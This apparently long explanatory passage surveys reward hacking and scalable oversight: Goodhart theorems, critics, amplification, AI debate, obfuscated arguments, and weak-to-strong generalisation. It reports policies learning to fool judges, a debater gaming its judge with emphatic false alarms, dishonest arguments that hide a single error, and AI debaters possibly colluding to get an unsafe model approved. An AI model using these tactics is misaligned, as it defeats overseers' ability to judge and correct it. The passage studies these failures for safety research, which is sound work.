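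The proof is easiest to follow for policies that can toss a coin at the start and remember the result. If a non-trivial proxy is not hackable, some policy is best by both measures and another is worst by both. A mixture can play the best policy with probability λ and the worst one otherwise. As λ goes from 0 to 1, the mixture's score rises steadily from the lowest to the highest on both measures, so any other policy matches some mixture on true quality and some mixture on the proxy. Suppose a policy matches the mixture with λ = 0.6 on true quality and the one with λ = 0.4 on the proxy. The mixture with λ = 0.5 then scores higher than that policy on the proxy and lower on true quality, so the proxy is hackable, which contradicts the assumption. The two values of λ must therefore be equal for every policy, which means that the proxy and true quality rank all policies the same way.

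Skalse and colleagues extend the result to policies without memory. It also holds if a developer considers only policies that score close to the maximum, or only those that act almost deterministically.

The theorem is less damaging than it sounds, because its definition of hackable is very broad. A proxy can count as hackable because of a tiny loss of quality, a pair of policies that training would never reach, or excellent behaviour that happens to score badly. Skalse and colleagues note that a robot is very unlikely to solve climate change while learning to wash dishes, and they stress that a hackable proxy is "far from a guarantee of hacking". Their proof also covers only environments with finitely many states and actions, and rewards that depend only on the current state and action.

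Skalse and colleagues reach a more hopeful result for a finite list of policies, where there are useful proxies that differ from the true reward and still can't be hacked. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects a condition in this result. The corrected condition is that the policies' visit counts, which record how often each policy takes each action in each state, must not all lie on a single line.

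Developers mostly care about the narrower question of whether the trained policy is better than the one they started with. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses feedback to correct a proxy reward and guarantees, under its assumptions, that the best policy according to the corrected proxy is no worse than a chosen reference policy.

The theorem is compatible with Leike's proof that a correct reward function exists, because the theorem applies only to functions that rank some policies differently from the true one. A nearly correct reward function therefore provides no general guarantee. Skalse and colleagues recommend using learned rewards to train a policy in a controlled setting and then checking the policy before deployment, but that check also needs a judge.

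### When a few errors are enormous

Most developers who use RLHF subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting policy. They maximise

average score − λ × KL(π‖π₀),

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. The reward model learned from answers like those of the starting policy, so it should be most reliable nearby. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that this protection can fail completely if the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed. That means that the chance of an error larger than t shrinks more slowly than any exponential as t grows, so huge errors are rare but not extremely rare.

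Consider a reward model whose errors exceed t with probability 1/t². One answer in a million then gets a score more than 1,000 points too high, and the average error among these answers is 2,000 points. A policy that gives such answers 1% of the time raises its average score by 20 points, at a KL divergence of about 0.08. If it instead gives answers with errors above a million points, once in every 100,000 answers, the gain is again 20 points, but the KL divergence is only about 0.00015. The other 99,999 answers are the same as before, so true quality has hardly changed. As the exploited errors get rarer and larger, the divergence can approach zero while the gain stays at 20 points.

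This does not work when errors are light-tailed. If the chance of an error above t is e^−t, a policy that produces errors above 1,000 points in 1% of its answers raises its average score by about 10, but its KL divergence is also about 10. With a higher threshold and a lower frequency, the same gain still requires about as much divergence. Kwa and colleagues prove that if errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, and true quality has no upper limit, then relaxing the KL penalty raises true quality without limit.

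They looked for heavy tails in two open reward models and found no clear ones. When they searched for text that one of the models would overrate, the best example was so improbable that using it 1% of the time would require a KL divergence of about 13, for a gain of less than 0.03 points. The search covered only a tiny fraction of possible texts, but the results are decent evidence that heavy tails don't explain the overoptimisation seen so far.

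A more likely explanation is that errors depend on quality. Such errors can do harm even when they are light-tailed and average out to zero. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which a judge scores very good and very bad results exactly, but makes large random errors on middling ones. The judge is right on average at every level of quality, but the highest scores go to middling results that were overrated by chance, and selecting for even higher scores still picks middling results.

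A developer can remove heavy tails by limiting the score to a fixed range. A grader that gives marks from 0 to 10 can't overrate an answer by more than 10 points. This does little harm when the score was only a rough opinion, but it can cause trouble when the real stakes are heavy-tailed. For example, a trading system with a capped reward is penalised no more for losing the whole firm than for losing a thousand pounds.

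The theorem proves only that these policies exist, and training may not find them. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that the score and the KL divergence would both grow. They conclude that the KL penalty cannot by itself explain why RLHF has worked as well as it has.

### A fixed opponent at Go

Irving's interviewer at 80,000 Hours pointed out that programs play Go far better than any human, and that reinforcement learning has not caused a disaster there. Irving replied that training does go wrong if the opponent never improves. The program learns tricks that work only against that opponent, so it quickly becomes a bad Go player and loses badly to a strong one. Irving, once a strong amateur, says that playing too many games against weak players made him worse.

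The reward in this example is perfectly accurate, because the rules settle who won and no rater or reward model is involved. But beating a weak player is poor evidence of playing well, and it becomes poorer evidence as the program gets better at beating that player. A reward model that a developer trains once and then freezes is like the fixed opponent, because the policy learns what works against that particular model.

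In Go, an easy remedy is to let the program play against copies of itself. As it improves, its opponent improves too, and a trick that stops working loses games. Essays and safety assessments have no such contest. The grader doesn't automatically improve when the writer does, and if two copies of a model share a false belief, neither is penalised for it.

### Stopping in time

The usual remedies for overoptimisation all help, but each depends on some access to true quality. With early stopping, the simplest remedy, the developer in the worked example should stop at about 150 answers, but knows this only because the table has a column for true quality. In practice, the developer could have experts carefully judge a few hundred answers at each of several distances, then fit α and β to the results. That is practical for a chatbot, whose answers experts can check given enough time, but not for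 the safety assessment, which has no answer key.

A KL penalty has the same difficulty, since somebody has to choose its strength. In the experiments by Gao and colleagues, a stronger penalty did not improve true quality at a given distance from the starting policy. It had the same effect as stopping early, although the researchers warn that this result may depend on their settings. Aouad and colleagues suggest letting the KL limit grow in proportion to log(pM), which does not require measuring true quality directly. But the developer has to estimate p, and the rule still assumes that the comparisons reflect true quality.

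An ensemble is a group of reward models trained separately. The developer can give each answer the lowest score it gets from any model in the group, so that a policy gains nothing by fooling only some of them. If four models give an answer 5 points and one gives it −2, the policy receives −2. This works well for errors that arise by chance in training, but if all five models learned from raters who liked confident answers, they will all overrate confidence. Aouad and colleagues list ensembles among the methods that can reduce overoptimisation, but according to the title of one study they cite, ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking".

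Fresh labels are the most promising remedy. The developer trains the policy for a while, asks people to compare its new answers, trains a new reward model on the results, and continues. Gao and colleagues estimated the benefit by dividing a distance d into k equal rounds. Each round contributes (d/k)(α − β log(d/k)), so the total is

d(α − β log d) + βd log k.

The last term is the gain from fresh labels. With α = 1 and β = 0.5, a single reward model gives no gain at d = 7.4, while four rounds over the same distance give about 5 points.

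Gao and colleagues did not test this estimate, which assumes that α and β stay the same in every round. That assumption is doubtful if the policy's work becomes harder to judge as it improves. Raters comparing answers in round four may make mistakes that they did not make in round one, and the new reward model will learn those mistakes. Fresh labels keep the reward model close to the raters' judgements but do not make those judgements more accurate.

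### The dispute over ordinary outcomes

Early alignment researchers worried about much simpler failures of judgement. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), including Yudkowsky and Soares, argued that even a small task such as filling a cauldron is hard to define so that a powerful machine could pursue it without serious side effects. Human values are complicated, and nobody knew how to write them down. In 2016 Soares wrote that "safely extracting preferences from a model of a human would be no easy task".

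Matthew Barnett responded in 2023, in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, that language models had made this part of the problem much easier. He argued that GPT-4 was already fairly good at extracting preferences from human data, and could judge ordinary outcomes nearly as well as ordinary people. Developers could now, he argued, use such a model as a reward function by describing an outcome to it and asking how good it was. He did not claim that GPT-4 cared about human values, or that MIRI had predicted AI would fail to understand them.

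This is convincing for ordinary outcomes. Given an accurate description of the cleaning robot's tricks with its eyes or the bleach, a model grader would mark them down even if nobody had listed them in advance. Much of what once looked like a problem of writing down human values is now a problem of giving the grader an accurate account of what happened.

Barnett asked his critics to name a moral judgement that people could make and models would still be unable to make by, say, 2028. One critic declined because he thought ordinary people couldn't do what was needed either, which was to directly pick out goals that would remain good if a superintelligence pursued them with all its ability. Matching human judgement is therefore not enough for acts whose consequences neither people nor models can trace. If a policy proposes releasing a new gene into an ecosystem, a person and a language model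 may both rate the plan as fine and be wrong for the same reason.

Optimisation makes such cases more common. If people and a model grader both correctly judge 999 in 1,000 plans picked at random, a policy that searches through a million plans will come across about 1,000 that they misjudge. If one of those looks better than every sound plan, the search will select it. Barnett's post itself lists a version of this problem, called edge instantiation, among the difficulties that early writers foresaw.

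Barnett accepts that GPT-4's good behaviour does not immediately imply that AI systems smarter than people will be easy to align. He still counts it as significant evidence in *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, partly because he thinks evaluating work is usually easier than producing it. The dispute therefore still depends on how often a judge can safely miss something.

Another participant in the discussion suggested that the two sides meant different things by "human values". Barnett meant roughly what people say when asked, while MIRI meant what people would conclude after something like ideal reflection. True quality, which assumes fully informed people, is closer to MIRI's meaning. The two meanings will rarely lead to very different judgements of a recipe or a holiday plan. For the safety assessment, however, a model trained to answer as people do can give only what people would say today.

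## Give the judge help from other AI systems

A model trained to judge as people do will miss what people miss. Scalable oversight tries to fix this by giving the judge AI assistants, which break questions the judge cannot answer into smaller ones the judge can. The assistants become more capable as policies do, which could let the judge keep up. Irving told 80,000 Hours that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all seem to plan to use some version of scalable oversight, while also training models to have good character and monitoring them closely.

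### Critics that look for flaws

In the simplest method, a second model acts as a critic. The policy rewrites part of the bank's program, the critic lists possible flaws and the lines involved, and the judge checks each flaw before giving a score. The developer trains the critic by rewarding it for flaws that the judge confirms. Engineers can also insert bugs into working code, so that the developer knows which flaws the critic should find.

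The critic's reward is itself a proxy. If a critic can explain a wrong currency symbol in one sentence but needs ten pages to explain a rare timing error, it will get more reward by looking for wrong symbols. Inserted bugs are similarly biased, because engineers insert the kinds of bug they think of.

A critic can also earn rewards for flaws that don't exist. Suppose the judge accepts 2% of false alarms, and a critic raises 100 of them against a sound program. The chance that the judge accepts at least one is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%. The developer can penalise false alarms, but only those that the judge recognises. The developer can also let the policy answer the critic, which leads to debate.

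### Splitting up the question

Iterated amplification, which Christiano and colleagues proposed in 2018, builds a capable model out of many small questions. Each round has four steps.

1. A person takes a hard question and splits it into easier ones.
2. Copies of the current model answer the easier questions, and the person combines their answers.
3. The developer trains a new model to give the combined answer directly.
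4. The new model replaces the copies, and the next round begins.

If the person asks five smaller questions each time, the first new model imitates a person with five assistants. The second imitates a person whose five assistants each have five assistants of their own. After four rounds, the model's answer imitates the result of working through a tree with 5⁴, or 625, questions at the bottom. Nobody has to understand more than one branching point at a time.

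The method assumes that hard questions can be split in this way and that the process introduces few errors. If the final answer depends on all 625 bottom answers, and each is independently right 99% of the time, there is a 0.2% chance that all of them are right. If each is right 99.99% of the time, the chance is 94%. People can ask the same question in several ways and compare the answers, but that helps only when the model doesn't repeat its mistake.

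Recursive reward modelling, from the 2018 paper by Leike and colleagues, uses AI assistants to help users evaluate work. Their example is a computer chip design, which a user cannot judge just by looking at it. The developer first trains several assistants on narrower tasks, such as measuring the chip's speed in simulation, estimating how hot it will get, and searching for security holes. The user reads their findings and scores the design, a reward model learns from these scores, and the developer trains the AI that designs the chip against the reward model. Once trained, this AI can help users evaluate work on a harder task.

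This method is more ambitious than imitation because the policy can find designs that no person would have thought of. But mistakes made early in the chain carry over to later systems. Suppose the security helper learned from people who never considered that a chip can leak a secret through the time it takes to process it. The designer would then receive full reward for chips with that flaw, and might go on to help evaluate other systems.

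### The debate game

Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed a zero-sum contest between two AI systems in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Each system answers the same question, then the two take turns making short statements, up to a fixed number. A judge reads the exchange and picks a winner. The developer trains both systems to win, typically by having a model debate a copy of itself. Irving and colleagues hoped that lying in this game would be harder than refuting a lie.

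*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from software. One system writes a large code change and another reviews it. The reviewer claims that a function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The first system traces the function step by step and defends the result. The reviewer objects to one step, which relies on library code, and the first system cites the library's documentation. The reviewer replies that the version on the company's servers differs from that documentation. The judge can now settle the dispute by looking up the version, without reading the rest of the change.

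The theoretical case extends the formulas for NP and co-NP. In a debate, the two sides take turns to choose what the judge looks at, and the theory asks which questions can be written in this form:

the answer to x is yes ⟺ there is an a₁ such that for every b₁ there is an a₂ such that for every b₂ … V(x, a₁, b₁, a₂, b₂, …) accepts.

The debater who argues for yes chooses each a, the opponent chooses each b, and V is the judge's quick check of the transcript. For example, the question might be whether the first player can force a win within ten moves in a board game with 40 legal moves in every position. There are about 10¹⁶ ways to play ten moves, but the debaters play just one game against each other, and the judge looks at the final position. If both play perfectly, the result gives the right answer.

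When the number of turns can grow with the length of the question, optimal debate lets a judge who works in polynomial time decide every question in PSPACE. These are the questions a computer can answer with unlimited time and memory that grows only polynomially with the length of the question. PSPACE includes NP and co-NP, so it covers the bank's question of whether any input makes the new program misbehave. A perfect opponent could refute a false claim of safety in one turn by naming such an input.

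The result assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power and use it to play optimally, that both are trying to win, and that the judge answers the last small question correctly. Training would also have to find the optimal strategies. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano extend the result to a still larger class of problems by letting a debater cross-examine a saved copy of the opponent, but this also requires debaters with unlimited computing power. They concluded that when the debaters' computing power is limited, debate can essentially support only conclusions that the debaters could have verified with their own computing resources, which is much less than they had hoped for.

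### An argument with one hidden error

They reached this conclusion after testing debate on people. Two debaters argued for different answers to a physics problem in front of a judge who did not know enough physics to solve it. The researchers only accepted judges who answered all five critical reasoning questions correctly and got at least one easy physics question wrong.

Dishonest debaters soon found tricks, and the researchers changed the rules to stop them. They made debaters state their claims in a fixed format to prevent evasive answers, and used cross-examination to catch words that changed meaning partway through. They could not save a copy of a human debater from earlier in the debate, so a teammate who had seen the debate only up to the disputed statement answered questions about it. But they found no rule that stopped a debater from building a long argument with a mistake that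 nobody could find.

A version in formal logic shows how this is possible. To defend a false claim X, the dishonest debater picks a statement B that neither side can tell is true or false, and asserts two things:

- If B, then X.
- If "if B, then X" is true, then X.

Together these two statements imply X. Since X is false, exactly one of them is false. It is the first if B is true and the second if B is false, because formal logic counts the first as true when B is false. Neither debater knows whether B is true, so neither can tell which statement is false.

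The dishonest debater can now split each assertion in the same way, using a new unknown statement each time. A true assertion splits into two true ones, and a false one always splits into one true and one false, so after ten rounds only one of the 1,024 assertions is false. The honest debater knows that the conclusion is wrong and that there must be an error, but can say only that each assertion has a 1 in 1,024 chance of being the false one. If the debate follows one line to the end, the judge will almost certainly find a true assertion there. Irving describes how the dishonest debater exploits this by telling the judge that an opponent who knew of a flaw could point to it.

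Physics problems don't come in this form, but Barnes and Christiano could build similar arguments for all the physics questions they studied. The debater chooses a subclaim that is probably true if the answer is right, and about as likely to be true as false if the answer is wrong. After repeating this enough times, the debater either reaches a position that is true or has collected useful false assumptions.

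The judge cannot simply distrust long arguments, because some true conclusions need them. Barnes and Christiano laid out honest arguments for comparison, and two of them had around 30 parts each when less than half the structure was filled in. The judge often had to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater at the end of a branch, a requirement they thought was probably unreasonable. An expert may also know the answer from long experience with similar problems but have no argument that a layperson could follow step by step.

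Spot checks help only if an argument is short or contains many errors. If one of an argument's 1,024 assertions is wrong, checking 100 at random finds the error about 10% of the time. If 100 are wrong, checking 30 finds at least one error about 95% of the time. Barnes and Christiano concluded that people can trust an argument in a debate if it is small enough to search for flaws, or if it can be wrong only if it has many flaws. They thought many important decisions lacked such an argument.

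The problem can also arise in amplification. A person might split a question into smaller ones that the model cannot answer, and this could look just like a good split. Irving thinks any method of scalable oversight may run into the problem when developers push it beyond what people can reliably supervise.

### Asking for probabilities

In prover-estimator debate, a protocol by Brown-Cohen and colleagues, the honest side no longer has to locate the error. One system, the prover, breaks the claim into subclaims, and the other, the estimator, gives the probability that each subclaim is true. The prover must then choose a subclaim and say whether its probability is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that subclaim.

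In the example with 1,024 assertions, the estimator can give each one a probability of 1,023/1,024. Together these probabilities imply one error on average, so they are consistent with the conclusion being false. If the prover picks an assertion at random and claims its probability is too low, it gains nothing on average, because the claim is right by 1/1,024 for 1,023 of the assertions and wrong by 1,023/1,024 for the other. The prover would have to know where the error is to win, whereas under the old rules the estimator's side lost because it didn't know.

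Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest estimator in this game can win on average against a dishonest prover without using much more computing power than the prover. They also prove that an honest prover can win against any estimator if it can answer the subclaims and its argument is stable, meaning that small changes in the subclaims' probabilities make little difference to the conclusion.

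The second condition rules out many arguments, including those that need every one of a large number of assertions to be true. Suppose an honest prover needs all 1,024 assertions, and all of them are true. A dishonest estimator can again give each a probability of 1,023/1,024, which is enough to cast doubt on the conclusion, and the honest prover loses because no human judge can reliably tell 99.9% from 100%. If the conclusion instead follows when any 600 of the 1,024 pieces of evidence hold up, the estimator has to lower their probabilities to about 79% or less on average to bring the conclusion's probability down to 50%, however the errors are related. The prover can then pick a probability that is far too low and show the judge why.

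The protocol therefore sensibly errs on the side of rejecting sound arguments. But an argument that a program has no security holes naturally depends on every part being right. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that the prover could supply enough reliable tests for the code to look correct even if some tests are doubtful. That approach is better suited to checking the code's ordinary behaviour than its security. The safety assessment may also be unstable, because its pieces of evidence share assumptions.

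The proofs also assume that both sides can use the same methods of reasoning. In online comments, Irving summarised this as requiring the estimator to know what the prover knows. He said that a different or stronger prover could lead the debate into areas that the estimator cannot defend. He told 80,000 Hours in 2026 that there was still no good solution to obfuscated arguments.

### Debates between language models

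In an early experiment on debate, Khan and colleagues (2024) had two copies of a language model argue for different answers to a question about a story, quoting passages to support them. Judges who had not read the story then chose between the answers. When the judges were weaker models, they chose correctly 76% of the time, and human judges did so 88% of the time, compared with 48% and 60% without debate. Kenton and colleagues (2024) then tried a wider range of tasks with model judges. The judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for an answer that may be wrong. They also did better with debate than alone when the debaters had a text that the judges lacked, but this comparison gave mixed results on other tasks.

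Debate is easier to judge when the debaters' advantage is a text hidden from the judge, because the honest debater can quote the sentence that matters and the judge can recognise it. An AI's advantage over its judge more often comes from skill, which is harder to convey by quoting.

In *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026), Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal tested this kind of gap on code, logic and mathematics. They paired a strong debater with a weaker judge, such as Claude Opus 4.6 with Opus 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3 Flash. Debate worked better than consultancy, but only when the judge was above a certain level of ability. This matters for superintelligence because, if that level rises with the debaters' ability, people will eventually fall below it.

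Irving doubts that such experiments can yet show much about obfuscated arguments. In his comments he called most later studies of scalable oversight too underpowered to detect the problem. He also told 80,000 Hours that models can manage only "a couple of turns" of adversarial reasoning before their accuracy decays, whereas people can argue for hours and exchange hundreds of points. Models with that limit cannot build or refute an argument with a thousand steps.

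### Training on the result of a debate

Debate was always meant as a way to train models, and a judge that does well on a fixed set of debates may do badly once models learn in training to exploit it. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reported the first gain in judges' accuracy from training models to debate. An earlier attempt had found no significant gain.

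*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Brown-Cohen and Kenton, Google DeepMind, August 2026) went further and measured whether debate training improves the policy's own answers. RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback. One policy, Alice, solves a competition mathematics problem, a second policy, Bob, attacks the solution, and Alice replies. A language model reads the exchange and decides whether Alice was right, and its decision is the reward. After training, only Alice's first answer matters, so Bob may lie as long as his attacks make Alice's answers better.

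In every setup without Bob, Alice learned to fool the judge. The judge's scores kept rising while Alice's true accuracy peaked early and then fell, as in the experiments of Gao and colleagues. With Bob, her accuracy rose higher and stayed there. Debate closed about 45% of the gap between the best accuracy under the judge alone and the best accuracy from training on the known answers. If those two figures had been 60% and 80%, for example, debate would have reached 69%.

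But Bob also learned to fool the judge. He pointed out real mistakes when there were some, but he also used bold type and capital letters and insisted that Alice's work contained a catastrophic flaw. In early runs with no limit on the length of his visible reply, accuracy collapsed. The prompts in the full paper, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), limit a debater to 150 words outside its hidden reasoning. Brown-Cohen and Kenton acknowledge that such a limit might also keep Bob from explaining a subtle flaw.

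This is good evidence that an opponent can slow down reward hacking in mathematics. It is weaker evidence for tasks without an answer key, because the researchers could see accuracy collapse only by comparing Alice's solutions with the known answers. A developer using the same procedure on safety assessments would see Bob winning more often, and could mistake this for Bob finding more flaws. Brown-Cohen and Kenton suggest using a more powerful model as a stand-in for the truth on fuzzy tasks. This could work as long as the developer has a judge more able than the policy.

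Researchers can imitate training with less compute by generating several versions of each debater's contribution and keeping the most successful. *Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization* reports that choosing among ten versions raised accuracy by 20–40% on tasks that included programming, visual puzzles and formal proofs, with judges weaker than the debaters. Where selection had begun to favour contributions that exploited the judge, extra rounds of debate reduced the damage. This is consistent with Irving, because a second or third round may help even if a tenth would not.

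In the same experiment, improving the policy against a fixed critic worked about as well as improving both together. But choosing among ten answers changes a policy only slightly, by a KL divergence of about 1.4 according to the best-of-n formula. A fixed critic might still work after such a small change but fail after long training, just as a Go player who trains against a fixed opponent eventually learns bad habits.

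Prover-estimator debate has done less well in practice than in theory. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou trained language models to play it on long reasoning tasks with checkable answers. Although they carefully matched the rewards to the theory's assumptions, the incentives were still misaligned. A single experiment like this cannot show whether the problem is the protocol itself or how the models learned to play it.

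### When the critic has the same blind spot

Every method so far relies on one AI system detecting another's errors. As with panels of human raters, this works badly when the systems make the same errors. If two models each answer 90% of yes-or-no questions correctly and their errors are independent, an answer they agree on is right nearly 99% of the time. If half of each model's errors are shared, this figure falls to about 94%.

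Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how similar models' mistakes are. Two very accurate models will often agree simply because both are right, so the measure adjusts for the agreement expected from accuracy alone. The researchers found that model judges gave higher scores to models similar to themselves, and that models' mistakes were becoming more alike as their capabilities grew. If the trend continues, AI checkers will become less useful just as people come to depend on them more.

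Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, give a more encouraging result. One model answers a question, and a second reads the answer without writing anything. The researchers then calculate how surprised the second model was by the first one's words:

surprise = exp(−(1/T) × Σ log p(word t)),

where T is the number of words or word fragments in the answer and p is the probability that the second model gave to each. If it gave every word a probability of one half, the surprise is 2. If it gave every word a probability of 1%, the surprise is 100.

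They tested whether the second model's surprise picks out wrong answers better than the first model's own uncertainty does. Their measure is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher value than a randomly chosen right one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. On MMLU, a large multiple-choice test of knowledge, surprise averaged 0.73 over all pairs of models and uncertainty averaged 0.59, though individual pairs varied a good deal.

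| Task | Model that answers | Model that checks | Answering model's own uncertainty | Checking model's surprise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | OLMo, 7 billion parameters | Qwen, 7 billion | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | Llama, 1 billion | Qwen, 7 billion | 0.56 | 0.65 |
| Trivia with a source text (TriviaQA) | Llama, 8 billion | Qwen, 7 billion | 0.86 | 0.77 |

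On MMLU, how well the check worked barely correlated with how much more capable the checker was than the policy (a correlation of 0.11). Gorbett and Jana suggest that differences between model families explain how well it worked. If so, a checker need not be stronger than the policy, as long as it makes different mistakes.

The two studies are compatible, because Gorbett and Jana used small models, with at most 8 billion parameters, while Goel and colleagues describe a trend as models improve. Also, no one trained the answering model to avoid surprising the checker. A model trained that way could learn to write what the checker expects, whether or not it is true.

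Irving wants the two sides of a debate to be similar, so that neither can use obfuscated arguments to hide anything from the other. But similar models also overlook the same things, and an error that neither sees will never come up in the debate. The pairs that Elasky and colleagues tested came from the same families. A developer could use a similar opponent to catch concealment and a different one to catch honest mistakes, though a different opponent may be easier to outmanoeuvre.

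People have blind spots too, and every protocol ends with a question for a human judge or a model trained to imitate one. Irving separates two requirements. The full argument, with every branch written out, must give a good answer despite its human judges' mistakes. Training must then produce a policy that gives such an answer. Systematic human bias can make the first fail before debate can help with the second. His example is safety research, because people "love to be optimistic" that a new safety scheme might work. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Hilton, Marie_DB and colleagues, 2025) also lists good human input among the things debate would need to supply a correct reward, along with a solution to obfuscated arguments and guarantees that training explores enough strategies to find the winning ones.

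### Yudkowsky and Irving on whether this can reach superintelligence

Yudkowsky objects to debate because the two sides may cooperate. In his 2022 list of reasons to expect disaster from advanced AI, he argued that schemes that play AI systems against each other stop working once the systems can coordinate by reasoning about each other's code. The debaters gain nothing within the game by cooperating, because their rewards always add up to zero. But if both care about something outside the game, such as getting an unsafe model approved, both may prefer fooling the judge to winning the debate.

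Brown-Cohen and Kenton accept part of this. They agree that AI systems that were already somewhat misaligned could easily collude, and that debate gives an accurate signal only if both sides try as hard as they can to win. They propose starting debate training early, before models are misaligned enough to collude, and relying on the training to keep models from gaining by colluding. That is reasonable for a model whose aims are still forming, but it would not help a developer who unknowingly started too late.

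Irving worries that a debate could mislead the judge even if the debaters do not collude. He expects that debaters who are superhuman, but still limited, could be much better at finding evidence for a false claim than evidence against it. He says nobody can currently prove, even in a simplified mathematical setting, that a method of scalable oversight would work for superintelligence. He also wants AI development to slow down now.

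Irving disagrees with Yudkowsky about whether researchers can find the obstacles in advance. *Eliezer Yudkowsky Post-Debate Reaction* (Shapira, 2026) discusses a May 2026 post by Yudkowsky on the "irretrievability" of developing superintelligence. If the first serious failure cannot be undone, researchers won't be able to repair a protocol after each trick, as Barnes and Christiano did with their human debaters. Irving hopes to make the repairs beforehand, by building mathematical models of debaters more capable than any that exist and designing small experiments that reproduce the same obstacles. His organisation, Resolution, is pursuing this alongside several other approaches because he does not know which will work.

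The record so far partly supports each of them. People debating physics problems exposed obfuscated arguments years before any AI system could have used them in earnest, and Irving is counting on this kind of advance warning. But the first version of the main theorem on prover-estimator debate mistakenly defined stability in terms of conditional probabilities, where the corrected version uses the overall probability of each subclaim. Three of the paper's six authors found and fixed the error before anyone had relied on the proof to train a superintelligence.

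## Train on easier work and draw on what the model knows

A developer who cannot improve the judge can instead train the policy only on work the judge can check. The bank could reward a policy only for short functions that an engineer can check completely, and then let it rewrite the whole program. The developer would be counting on the policy to learn how to write correct code and to keep doing so when nobody can check.

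The policy doesn't have to learn everything from the rewards, which improves the odds of the bet. A large language model has already been trained on a vast amount of code and discussion of code, and it may know more than its judge about what makes a program correct. If so, training only has to get the model to use that knowledge.

### What has to carry over

Bowkis and colleagues distinguish the true task, which is the work people want done, from the training proxy, which is easier work that stands in for it. In their example, the true task is to design an experiment that reveals whether a model is behaving honestly, and the training proxy is to predict the results of existing honesty tests. The developer knows those results, so scoring the predictions is easy. The method works only if policies that do well on the proxy also do well on the true task, and if both the skill and this link carry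 over from training to deployment.

Bowkis and colleagues worry less about the move to deployment, because a developer can keep training on data from actual use. The link between the proxy and the true task is harder to secure. If the existing honesty tests all miss a certain kind of lie, a policy could predict their results perfectly and still design experiments that miss it. The developer could not notice this, because measuring how well the training carried over requires scoring the true task, and the developer chose a proxy because nobody could do that.

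The same trouble can arise with a policy that reviews code. If a developer rewards it for finding flaws in short programs, it might learn to report every flaw, or it might learn to report every flaw that an engineer would confirm. On short programs the engineer confirms exactly the flaws that exist, so both rules produce the same reports and earn the same reward. On the bank's program the two rules produce different reports, and nobody can tell which rule the policy has learned.

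Some researchers expect that training models on an ever wider range of mostly checkable tasks will also improve their performance on tasks that can't be checked. For example, models already write well, although no program can score prose. Bowkis and colleagues reply that people judge prose fairly reliably, so the skill probably comes from human feedback and self-critique on similar writing. If so, good writing is only weak evidence that such training would improve performance on the safety assessment, which people misjudge.

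They see two ways to gain confidence in a proxy. Researchers could understand generalisation well enough to predict it, or score the true task better, for instance through debate, and check the proxy against those scores. Researchers can also rehearse on tasks with known answers, using a judge that doesn't know them and measuring how far a policy surpasses its judge.

### Weak supervisors and strong students

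Weak-to-strong generalisation occurs when a strong model learns from a weaker supervisor's labels and performs better than those labels. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI studied it in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), using a small model to stand in for people and a large one for a superhuman system. Their procedure has three steps.

1. Train a small model on the right answers to some questions. This is the weak supervisor.
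2. Have the supervisor answer new questions, and train a large model, the student, on those answers, mistakes included.
3. Train another copy of the large model on the right answers. Its performance is the strong ceiling.

The performance gap recovered, or PGR, is

PGR = (trained strong model − weak supervisor) / (strong ceiling − weak supervisor).

If the supervisor answers 60% of questions correctly, the ceiling is 90% and the student reaches 75%, the PGR is 15/30, or 0.5. A student that copied its supervisor exactly would score 0, and one that matched the ceiling would score 1. A student with a high PGR can still make many errors. At 0.8, the student in this example answers 84% of questions correctly and gets roughly one in six wrong.

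A student model can become more accurate than the labels it learns from if the supervisor's mistakes are scattered at random. The right answer is then still the most common label for each kind of question, so a student that learns a general rule will tend to learn the right one. Burns and colleagues add that a pretrained model may already represent the relevant concept, so the labels only have to indicate which concept to use. When the mistakes follow a simple pattern, such as human raters favouring confident answers, the student may learn that pattern instead.

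The experiments used models from the GPT-4 family whose pretraining compute spanned seven orders of magnitude. The tasks came from 22 language datasets, chess puzzles, and the comparisons OpenAI used to train ChatGPT's reward models.

| Task | PGR from plain training on weak labels | What raised it |
|---|---|---|
| Language datasets | Often above 50% for the largest students, but about 25% with the smallest supervisor | A confidence term, to nearly 80% with the smallest supervisor |
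| Chess puzzles | Near 0 with the smallest supervisors, above 40% when the two models were close in size | Passing labels up through models of intermediate size |
| ChatGPT reward modelling | About 10%, and almost never above 20% | Extra training on the text of the answers, by 10–20 points |

The confidence term lets the student disagree with its supervisor. In simplified form, training reduces

(1 − α) × (mismatch with the weak label) + α × (mismatch with the student's own best guess).

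Suppose the weak label on a yes-or-no question is no, but the student gives yes a probability of 80%. With the usual logarithmic measure of mismatch, the sum is lowest when the student gives yes a probability of α. The student therefore learns to answer no if α = 0, but if α = 0.75 it moves only from 80% to 75% and still answers yes. It would keep a wrong answer just as firmly, which is the weakness of any policy that grades itself. Burns and colleagues found that the term slightly hurt the smaller students.

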